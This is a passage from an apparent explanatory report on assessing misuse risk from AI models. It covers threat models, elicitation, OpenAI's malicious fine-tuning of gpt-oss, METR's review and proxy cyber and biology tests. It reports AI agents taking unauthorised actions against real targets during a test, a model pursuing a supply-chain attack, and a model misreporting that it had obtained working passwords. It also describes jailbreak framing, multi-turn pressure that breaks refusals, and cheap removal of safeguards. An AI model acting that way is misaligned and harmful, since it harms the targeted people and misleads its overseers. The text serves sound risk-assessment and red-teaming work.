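The profile affects how the assessor tests the model. People at the lowest tier of technical sophistication can only write prompts, so the assessor can imitate them without retraining the model. People at the fourth tier can change the model's weights, so a test that didn't change the weights would underestimate what they can do. The assessor can also change one attribute and keep the other five fixed, for instance to see whether the gang becomes much more dangerous if it hires a programmer.

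Zhang argues that comparisons between developers need this kind of shared description of the attacker. Two developers may both report that a model gives little help with cyberattacks, even though one assumed the attacker was a student and the other assumed a professional team. With a shared description, developers can still disagree about which attackers to worry about, but readers will be able to see that they disagree.

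The taxonomy's tiers allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 profiles, but it doesn't show which of them correspond to real people. It describes what misusers have and can do, but not what they want or how many of them there are, both of which NIST asks assessors to consider. The organisational tiers also come partly from a study of 254 terrorist cases between 1970 and 2007, when a group had to recruit more people to get more work done. A group with a capable model may no longer need to do so.

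Zhang also found that the developers who describe potential misusers in the greatest detail mostly keep their models on their own servers. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, so the least information is available about open-weight models, for which a mistake would be hardest to correct.

### A threat model checked against a real campaign

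In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its Claude model for espionage. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002 and was confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, a programming tool, to target about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The operators got the model to cooperate by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work.

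Amazon's safety policy, published nine months earlier, had a section on cyberattacks in which, according to Zhang, the misuser was "a moderately skilled actor", such as somebody with an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. A developer with that threat model would test whether its AI can teach hacking to people who are not very good at it. GTG-1002 already knew how to hack, but the AI gave it extra labour, so a few operators could supervise work that would otherwise have taken a whole team.

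The usual step analysis can miss what a model adds for skilled misusers, because it looks only for steps at which a lack of skill stops people. A skilled group has no such steps, so the assessor will conclude that the model adds little. The assessor should therefore ask whether the misuser can do each step at all, and how many times a month. The fraud table covers the second question, so it can show a gain even for people who already know how to commit fraud.

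NIST's draft, written ten months before the disclosure, matches the disclosed case better. It lists automating a cyberattack as an example of misuse and recommends a separate threat model for a nation state. But NIST offered these as examples to consider, and did not predict that a state would use a commercial product whose owner could watch the accounts.

The case is limited as evidence because nearly all the information about it comes from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could check. Anthropic saw the campaign only because the model was running on its servers. If the group had used an open-weight model on rented computers, the campaign might never have been disclosed, and assessors would still be using the older threat model. The disclosure has not led to a standard description of such a misuser. When Zhang surveyed the policies in April 2026, Anthropic's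 two documents described several kinds of people who might seek biological or chemical weapons but none who might carry out cyberattacks.

### Ranking the list

By this stage the assessor may have thirty or forty threat models but only enough money to test five. Four criteria help in choosing them: how much harm one successful misuse would do, how many people it could affect, whether anyone could undo the harm, and whether a credible misuser could carry it out under the stated assumptions. Samwald and colleagues list similar criteria and add how quickly the harm occurs, whether it triggers other harms, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate damage.

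A natural way to combine the criteria is to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. The scores below are invented. A 5 for permanence means nobody could undo the harm.

| Misuse | Severity | Reach | Permanence | Plausibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud against hospitals | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 80 |
| Closing a hospital group's emergency departments | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 96 |
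| Releasing a dangerous pathogen | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 125 |
| Making sexual images of real people without consent | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 300 |

The product is a poor guide, although it looks precise. Raising the pathogen's plausibility from 1 to 3 increases its product to 375 and moves it from second place to first, yet plausibility is the score the assessor can defend least well. The scale also treats a pandemic as only two and a half times as severe as a stolen payment. A table of small whole numbers cannot replace the proper estimates of probability and damage that come later in the assessment.

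It is safer to take the leading candidates under each criterion separately, and to drop one only for a reason that somebody else could check. For example, an assessor could drop a misuse because the gang involved could not get the materials, but not because it scored 80.

The assessor should then ask what testing each misuse could add to existing knowledge. People have used AI to make sexual images of real individuals for years, so it is already clear that this is possible. A test should instead check whether the new model's safeguards hold and whether it makes the abuse easier than existing tools do. For the pathogen there is no record to consult, and testing may be the only source of evidence about the model's contribution. Police and banks know a lot about the fraud, but not how well this particular model can keep up a correspondence with a suspicious accountant.

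### Which harms are missing

Even a careful ranking misses any harm left off the list. Developers' safety policies cover a narrow range of harms. Zhang reports that nearly all of them set thresholds for two areas, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Allmendinger and colleagues cite work by Rao and others, who compared recorded incidents with model cards (the documents developers publish alongside a model) and found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation.

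Allmendinger and colleagues examined a different kind of list, the risks that companies disclose to investors. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the 24 types from the MIT catalogue. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder.

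Company filings from both before and after the event were available for 1,901 incidents. In 950 of these, or 50 per cent, the company had disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next regular filing. That share was 33 per cent for system failures, such as a driver-assistance feature that causes a crash, and 42 per cent for fraud, scams and manipulation. For disinformation and surveillance it was 97 per cent (62 of 64).

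The share of incidents involving a risk that companies had failed to disclose fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But it barely fell for what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance, damage to news media and the concentration of power. For these incidents, the share was 99 per cent before 2024 and has been 96 per cent since.

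The researchers' explanation is that a crash costs the company money, while harm to the public seldom gives any one person a claim against the company. They could not observe the costs, so some companies may have had a material risk and not disclosed it. Their result depends little on how finely they sorted the risks. Even when they counted any disclosed AI harm as a match, 26 per cent of incidents remained undisclosed.

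The study of these filings shows that a list written for one kind of reader can leave out almost everything that hurts other people. A developer's list of misuses also has particular readers, chiefly regulators and security officials, so it may have similar gaps. However, the filings are not misuse assessments, and many of the incidents were accidents. The study also excludes private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safety policies matter most here, so it cannot show what those policies omit. An assessor can guard against such gaps by reviewing the candidate misuses from each potential victim's perspective, asking what a hospital, a teenager or a journalist would have most reason to fear.

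Incident databases have their own bias because they depend on news coverage. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the databases miss unreported incidents and contain too many about large, English-speaking companies. About two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents came from a single database that groups news stories automatically, and companies reported fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901. A deepfake of a film star will quickly reach the databases, but a firm that has lost money to fraud may tell nobody, and successful spying goes unreported. A recorded incident is therefore a good reason to add a misuse to the list, but a low count is not a good reason to remove one.

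### The dispute over attention

Some critics think the choice of priorities is itself harmful. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the overwhelming focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had pushed aside discussion of how armed forces already use AI, including for surveillance and selecting targets. A similar complaint is that these priorities neglect everyday abuse, such as scams and fake sexual images, which already has many victims.

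Official documents give the critics some support. NIST's draft names sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults as current harms within its scope, but the two appendices that apply its guidance to particular dangers cover chemical and biological misuse and cyberattacks. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), an American civil liberties group, pointed out that the draft does not help developers prevent bias or unlawful discrimination, though it accepted that one document could not cover everything. The European Code includes fake sexual images, privacy and discrimination among its examples, but a provider can drop them at the next stage if older models already cause the same harm, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. The AI Act largely excludes military systems.

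Defenders of the present priorities reply that nobody can learn about rare, severe harms by waiting for incidents. As in the earlier hypothetical example of hospital attacks, years without an incident are weak evidence about a rare danger, and developers replace their models long before a useful record could build up. The first incident might also kill thousands of people, which would far outweigh the value of anything learned from it. Everyday abuse, by contrast, produces evidence all the time, so developers can improve their safeguards as they go.

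The reply is a convincing reason to test for catastrophes that have never happened, but a much weaker reason to leave other harms off the list. Evidence about everyday abuse helps only if somebody collects it, and a developer that releases the model's weights cannot improve the safeguards afterwards. The two sides compete more for attention than for laboratory time, because the cheapest way to study a common abuse is usually to talk to its victims and the police, which takes nothing away from an expensive biological test.

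Surveillance and military use are harder to fit in, because the user may be a government with a contract and a purpose that is legal under its own laws. These uses are neither rare nor hypothetical, but a procedure that starts from criminals and terrorists will miss them. The assessor has to add the government to the list of actors deliberately, assume it has realistic resources and access, and work through the same steps as for any other actor. A developer that hopes to sell to that government may be reluctant to do this, which is a good reason to have outsiders review the list before testing starts.

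## Finding how capable a misuser could make the model

After choosing which misuses to test, the assessor finds out how well the model could perform for a misuser. Researchers call this *elicitation* because it means drawing out the model's best performance.

If an assessor gets a model to solve 25 per cent of a set of tasks, somebody with a better method might get it to solve 50 per cent. The assessor's result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, but a claim about the worst case needs an upper bound, a figure that the misuser could not beat.

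Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that today's tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

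### The best score within a budget

A model's "best performance" depends on who is trying to obtain it. A sensible target is the best score that the assumed misuser could reach by any method they can afford. If *s(m)* is the score that method *m* produces, *c(m)* is what the method costs the misuser, and *B* is the misuser's budget, the target is

S(B) = the largest s(m) among all methods with c(m) ≤ B.

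An assessor considering the extortion gang with $50,000 and a downloaded model could test how often the model finds flaws in copies of hospital software. The figures in this example are invented.

| Method | Cost to the gang | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | $100 | 10% |
| The same, after removing the model's refusals | $500 | 25% |
| The same, with tools and 20 attempts at each task | $8,000 | 40% |
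| The same, after further training on software flaws | $45,000 | 48% |
| The same, after a much larger training run | $600,000 | 65% |

An assessor who stopped at the second row would report 25 per cent, while one who tried every method the gang could afford would report 48 per cent. Even 48 per cent might be too low, because the gang may know of a $20,000 method that is missing from the table and scores 55 per cent.

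The gang cannot afford the large training run in the last row, but the assessor should still test it. If that run had scored only 50 per cent, the assessor could argue that the gang was unlikely to get far above 48 with much less money. Giving the assessor more money and skill than the misuser has is probably the best way to approach an upper bound on what the misuser could achieve. It does not prove one, because the assessor could search hard and still miss a better method.

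Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a similar target, the performance somebody could get with as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. It concedes that a score can always be improved further, so nobody has settled how much elicitation is enough. A budget determines which methods count, but the assessor still has to search among them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that trying them all would be impractical. Even one standard kind of fine-tuning can vary in its training data, number of steps and step size, and the choice of data alone can make a large difference.

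The resources a misuser needs for a method also depend on what other people have already done. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, sort misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who never change a model's weights to well-resourced groups comparable to a developer's own team. They warn against looking at each tier separately, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. An assessor who assumes an unskilled misuser must therefore still consider modified versions, and if the assessment covers three years, should assume that many of them will require only a download.

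Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, say that ordinary tests give a lower bound on worst-case behaviour and that tests on modified models give "tighter upper bounds". The claim about upper bounds is reasonable if the misuser can only write prompts, since retraining a model usually draws out more capability than prompting does. But if the misuser can also retrain the model, testing the assessor's retrained version gives only a better lower bound.

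### Choosing the methods

The cheapest step is usually to test a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests. Researchers at the think tank RAND made such versions of several open-weight models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, describes removing the safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". She adds that getting information out of a model is only one small step towards a biological attack. Some researchers have built models that resist thousands of steps of retraining, but Casper and colleagues note that that much retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

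A non-refusing version is also useful for assessing a hosted model. Users of a hosted model cannot retrain away its refusals, but they may find wording that gets past them, or split a harmful request into parts that look harmless. The assessor cannot try every trick, so they use a version with no refusals to approximate what a misuser could get from the model after finding one that works.

The misuser will probably have tools, and a model with a web browser can look up facts it never learned. A browser also makes the test harder to run fairly, because the model may find the answers online. If the assessor blocks the pages that contain them, the model has to work the problem out, as it would against a real target for which nobody has published a solution.

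Any misuser can have the model attempt a task several times, because this takes only computing power. How much the extra attempts help depends on whether the misuser can recognise a success. They can run a program to see if it breaks into a computer, but they may not know which of ten different answers to a question about a laboratory procedure is right.

Further training is the most expensive method and the hardest for an assessor to choose well. It can reveal abilities that a model has but does not show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tests how well this works. The researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them without it and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. Because they had hidden the ability themselves, they knew what full recovery would look like, which an assessor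 of a new model never does. Such fine-tuning does not show how much a model would gain from tools, from software that organises its work, or from a training run large enough to teach it something new.

Fine-tuning may also restore knowledge that a developer left out on purpose. Developers of models that specialise in proteins sometimes justify an open release by saying that they removed dangerous material from the training data. The British government's AI Security Institute studied such models, and its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) concludes that the filtering was effective and selective but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

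Outside assessors can use these methods only if the developer lets them. AISI points out that an auditor who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs cannot assess the risks of modifying it. AISI recommends that auditors have full access when estimating the worst case.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released its two open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They object to the earlier practice of reporting how often an open-weight model refused unsafe prompts, because that describes only the version the developer releases.

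The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars. This adversary could not have built a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but it could train gpt-oss a good deal further. The researchers used OpenAI's own best reinforcement learning methods, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

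They did this in two stages. First, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. It still did about as well as before on general tests. Then they tried to make it better at biology or hacking. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal and 264 practice challenges. They published only an outline of the method and did not release the modified models.

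OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" level of dangerous capability. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that its hosted model o3 was below this level in both fields, so a modified gpt-oss that scored below o3 would probably be below it too. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to see how much it would add to what people could already download.

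### Refusal mistaken for inability

One of the biology tests, Gryphon Free Response, requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and refusals counted as wrong answers. The zero therefore did not measure how much the model knew. After malicious fine-tuning, the same model scored above human experts, who scored about 20 per cent.

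If a test scores refusals as zero, the result is roughly

observed score = (1 − refusal rate) × score on the questions answered.

Suppose a model refuses 95 per cent of questions and scores 60 per cent on the rest. Its overall score is 0.05 × 60, or 3 per cent. A model that answers everything and knows almost nothing could also score 3 per cent. The two are equally safe if the first model's refusals hold, but the first is much more dangerous in the hands of someone who can remove them.

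To correct for refusals, it is safer to remove them and run the test again than to divide the observed score by the share of questions answered. Dividing doesn't work for gpt-oss on the Gryphon test, because the model answered no questions. It can also mislead when a model answers some questions, since those may be the more innocent ones and may have easier answers.

A model might also give poor answers without openly refusing, which is harder to spot. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives this as a reason for active elicitation, which helps to check that nobody has adjusted a model to fail a test it could pass.

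### What the tests found

The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the two models did about equally well on average.

| Biology test | What it asks for | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that specialists seldom write down | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
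| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on threat creation | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests | Knowledge of pathogens and laboratory methods | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

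Even after training on protocols with deliberate errors, the model was still worse than human experts at finding such errors. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and letting the model use a browser. Asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not help, perhaps because a model that misunderstands a question tends to repeat the same mistake.

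The cyber tests were capture-the-flag challenges, where the model has to break into a small prepared program or system and find hidden text, and cyber ranges, where it has to complete a chain of steps in a simulated network. On the professional-level challenges, fine-tuning seemed to raise gpt-oss's score slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. On the five ranges, four of which OpenAI classed as easy, every model scored 0 per cent without hints.

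The methods that had worked in biology helped little with the cyber tasks. gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It had a browser but did not try to use it in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing found something helpful in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up too early on a promising approach.

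Wallace and colleagues then tried other methods, including training gpt-oss on another model's successful solutions and having it propose several next steps and choose the best one. They report that none of their additional cyber methods, including repeated attempts, added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. However, the gain from repeated attempts depends on how many the misuser can make.

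These zeros apply to models from mid-2025. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* notes that Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

### How far repeated attempts can go

A model that succeeds on 1 per cent of independent attempts has, as in the earlier example, about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred. For any success rate *p* and number of attempts *k*, the chance is

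1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a misuser needs 138 attempts for a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A model that looks almost useless on one attempt can therefore be quite useful to someone willing to try many times.

A real set of tasks does not behave like this, because some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the model still succeeds on 1 per cent of first attempts overall, but a fifth of the tasks are fairly easy (4.5 per cent each) and the rest are very hard (0.125 per cent each). The expected share of tasks solved is then:

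| Attempts at each task | All tasks equally hard | A fifth easier, the rest harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 29% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 77% |

The model solves nearly all the easier tasks within the first hundred attempts. After that, more attempts help only with the hard ones, so the curve flattens, and it now takes about 930 attempts to reach 75 per cent. If the model could never solve some of the tasks, the curve would level off below 100 per cent.

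Wallace and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns by replacing *k* in the formula with *k* to the power α. When α is 1, every attempt counts in full. If α were 0.5, a hundred attempts would count as only ten independent ones, and the 63 per cent above would fall to about 10. They fitted *p* and α to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to reach 75 per cent on the professional set. They call the estimate naive. It also relies on the assumption that no challenge is impossible, because the formula approaches 100 per cent as the number of attempts grows.

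Whether a misuser could make 367 attempts depends on the misuse. Wallace and colleagues think this number might be feasible for a well-resourced group that searches published software for flaws on its own computers, where nobody sees the failures. The assessor should assume far fewer attempts against a live hospital network, where a failed break-in may alert the target.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method before running the experiments on gpt-oss. One of them, METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, published an account of its review in October 2025. METR saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and results from applying the method to another model, o4-mini.

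OpenAI asked METR only for recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned elicitation or extra tests, and would take no more than 14 working days to carry out with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. Its non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. METR removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says it did not change its conclusions.

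METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already passed the expert level. An early version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI corrected it, ran all the models again, and added the training data with deliberate errors. METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by inability, and OpenAI published results for a version of gpt-oss trained only to stop refusing.

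By OpenAI's count, it adopted nine of the 17. METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Adopted, according to METR |
|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 |

METR does not explain the difference. It may come from an urgent request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR counts as only partly addressed because OpenAI did not publish its thresholds. The pattern in the table matters more than this disagreement over one recommendation. OpenAI took most of the advice about getting more capability out of the model, but only a third of the advice about testing it in more ways. The review is therefore better evidence about the quality of the fine-tuning than about the breadth of the tests.

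METR's brief also excluded some ways the model could become more dangerous. For example, a biology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate reasons and publish the new version, which a misuser could then start from. The company might have far more money and data than OpenAI's assumed adversary.

### What OpenAI could have missed

Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why they may not have reached the model's limit. Their training dataset was fairly small, and in cybersecurity it covered codes and ciphers well but included no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were also simple, whereas other researchers had improved results with software that tracks progress and divides a job among several copies of a model. This gap matters because gpt-oss often failed through bad time management and clumsy use of tools, which better software might reduce. The cyber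 result is good evidence that more training of the same kind would not have helped much, but weaker evidence about what a skilled programmer could achieve by misusing the model.

The researchers also did not try to restore the biological knowledge that OpenAI had left out when it filtered hazardous material from the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction, and found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. They took this as a sign that a misuser might gain little from extra biology data. This evidence is indirect, and they acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents could still make the model more capable.

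The researchers did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. They did test Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to get some idea of what browsing could add. Otherwise, they compared gpt-oss near its best with its rivals more or less as released.

Because of this omission, the rivals' true limits are probably higher than their scores. That makes the estimate of how much gpt-oss adds to what people can already download more cautious, but it also means the scores understate how much a misuser could do with any open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open-weight models without greatly advancing it, but they warned that the results were noisy and that a series of small increases could add up.

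### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had published tests with adversarial fine-tuning before release. They worry that without common tests of this kind, developers have a reason to add superficial safeguards that look good in ordinary evaluations.

At least one developer, Thinking Machines, has since repeated part of the exercise. It fine-tuned its open-weight model Inkling, released in July 2026, and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then tested both on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks. The company reports that the modified versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and says that the company used such versions to estimate the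 model's hidden capability.

This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's study. Thinking Machines gives no scores for the modified versions, so readers cannot tell how close the comparison was. It describes training the models to comply, as in OpenAI's first stage, but not training them to become better at biology or hacking. The result is therefore better evidence about a misuser who removes the refusals than about one who can spend a million dollars on further training. An outside group, FAR.AI, tested Inkling for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, and Thinking Machines says none of its outside testers found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models.

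Meta instead assessed Muse Glimmer, which it released in August 2026, by comparing it with other models. The model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, does not mention adversarial fine-tuning. On biology and chemistry tests, Meta found Glimmer roughly level with models of its size and weaker than larger open-weight ones. For example, it scored 37 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, while the much larger Kimi K3 scored 48. Meta rated Glimmer's cyber risk "moderate or lower" because it is generally weaker than Meta's Muse Spark, which had the same rating.

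The comparison with Kimi K3 is partly persuasive, because a misuser who wants the best available help with biology has little reason to start with a weaker model. But cost also matters. Meta designed Glimmer to run on a single consumer graphics card, while even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory across several specialised chips. A misuser with a few thousand dollars might be able to retrain Glimmer but not Inkling. A retrained Glimmer could then achieve the best score possible on that budget, and Meta's tests of the released version do not show what that score would be.

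Z.AI has helped write a framework that treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before an open-weight release. In it, Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, with vetted security partners testing it in controlled settings before the company published the weights. They do not say there whether any of the testers fine-tuned the model.

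## Testing on proxy tasks

Once the model performs about as well as a misuser could make it, assessors need to test it, but they can almost never carry out the real misuse, because that could cause the harm the assessment is meant to prevent. They can't attack a working hospital to find out whether a model would help to close it, for example, or release a pathogen as a trial. They therefore use proxy tasks, such as exam questions about laboratory work or a break-in at a simulated company.

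Even proxy tasks can be dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on.

### Question sets, experts and simulations

Assessors mostly choose between three kinds of test. (Trials with human participants measure something else, namely what people achieve with the model's help.)

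| Method | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Low, once experts have written the questions | Low, with no equipment and no opponent | High, since every model gets the same questions |
| Expert red-teaming | High for every model, because specialists must give their time | Higher, since the tester can react to each answer | Low, since another expert may reach another verdict |
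| Simulated environments | High to build, fairly low to run | Depends on what the builders leave out | High for the environment, though one model's runs differ |

Zhang describes the Virology Capabilities Test as a set of 322 scenario-based questions, which virologists with PhDs wrote to test the practical know-how needed in a virology laboratory. It focuses on troubleshooting, which matters for misuse because someone who follows published instructions can still get stuck when an experiment fails. A high score shows that a model gives good advice when an expert has described the problem clearly, but not that a novice could describe the problem, carry out the advice or get the materials. The same know-how is useful to people who develop vaccines.

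In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can follow up on a vague answer, which isn't possible with a fixed set of questions. Zhang reports that such exercises with Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model multiplied researchers' efforts but could not produce truly novel insights. A multiple-choice test would be unlikely to reveal that, but the finding also depends on who the experts were and what resources they had.

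An assessor can save money by giving cheap tests to every model and expensive ones only to models that do well. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, recommends the expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. This works only if the cheap tests do not clear a dangerous model. Vanschoren warns that a model with unremarkable general scores can still be dangerous in a particular field, so the first round should include questions from that field.

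### Separating knowledge, refusals and harm

A single test usually covers only part of a misuse. A model may have extensive knowledge of dangerous chemistry but refuse to discuss it, or it may refuse nearly everything but give excellent help on the few requests it accepts. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured three parts of a misuse on the same models: the model's knowledge, whether its refusals hold under pressure, and how usable its help is when it complies. They tested twelve commercial models on biology and chemistry, and ran a small cybersecurity pilot on three.

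The knowledge test used 3,773 questions with four options each. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 44 per cent of the chemistry questions right, but blind guessing would get 25 per cent. If a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, GPT-3.5 Turbo knew (44 − 25) ÷ 75, or about 25 per cent, of the answers. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5 got 79.5 per cent right and knew about 73 per cent. Jin and colleagues use a more elaborate calculation that also allows for the difficulty of each question. Most of the questions are about ordinary science, and only 304 are about specific hazards.

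To test refusals, another AI model led conversations based on 298 scenarios and pushed harder for harmful help over five rounds. Average scores ranged from 60.2 out of 100 for DeepSeek-V3 to 99.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8. In one conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused in the first round and complied fully by the fifth, so a one-round test would have recorded a refusal.

To measure harm, researchers asked models 200 open questions and scored how usable the answers were, but only when the model complied. Models with stronger refusals gave help that was no less usable when they complied.

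Separate scores for refusal and usability matter because the conditions of release affect each one differently. Suppose model A refuses 98 per cent of dangerous requests and its other answers score 60 for usability, while model B refuses 40 per cent and scores 50. The average harm score per request is 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 for A and 0.60 × 50 = 30 for B, so B is much more dangerous if a misuser has to use the hosted models as they are. But if the misuser can download both models and remove their refusals, the comparison is roughly 60 against 50, and A is more dangerous, assuming the few answers it gave were typical of those it would give without refusals.

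FUSE assumes an attacker with general scientific knowledge but no specialist training, no laboratory and only ordinary access to a hosted model. It leaves out physical work and long tasks that a model does on its own, so it covers the parts of a misuse in which the model contributes text.

### What failure and success can show

If a model fails at a task that is necessary for a misuse and easier than the misuse itself, that is evidence that it could not carry out the misuse. If it succeeds at the task, it may still be unable to carry out the misuse for other reasons.

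To close a hospital, the extortion gang must get into its network, take control of it, and do the damage before anybody stops it. The gang's chance of doing all three can't be higher than its chance of doing any one of them. If tests show that it has at most a 2 per cent chance of taking control, its chance of closing the hospital is also at most 2 per cent. Suppose instead that the tests put its chance of taking control at 60 per cent, but that it has only a 20 per cent chance of getting in and, once in control, a 10 per cent chance of doing the damage before anybody stops it. Its overall chance is then 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.10, or 1.2 per cent, which is below the 2 per cent limit in the first case despite the higher test result.

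The inference from failure depends on several conditions:

- The step is necessary. If the gang could buy stolen passwords, a model's failure to guess passwords would tell the assessor little.
- The test is no harder than the real step.
- The assessor has drawn out the model's best performance and made enough attempts.
- The model failed because it lacked the ability in question, and not because of a broken tool or an unrelated obstacle.

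An assessor can infer from a success that the misuse is feasible only if the test is at least as hard as the real step, the misuser could get the same access, tools and budget, and the misuser could also carry out the rest of the misuse. An easy test is therefore better for ruling a misuse out, and a hard, realistic one is better for showing that it is possible. One test can do both only if it closely matches the real step, and few tests do.

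Krueger's warning that tests can show danger but not safety is a useful check on the first inference. A model's failure on a proxy task never proves that the model is safe, because an assessor can rarely be certain that all four conditions hold. But the failure is still evidence of safety, and that evidence becomes stronger as the assessor confirms more of the conditions.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

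AISI's cyber ranges illustrate both inferences. AISI had earlier relied on capture-the-flag puzzles. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look round the network to a full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker aims to steal data from a protected database, and nine milestones mark its progress. The model works alone with standard security-testing tools.

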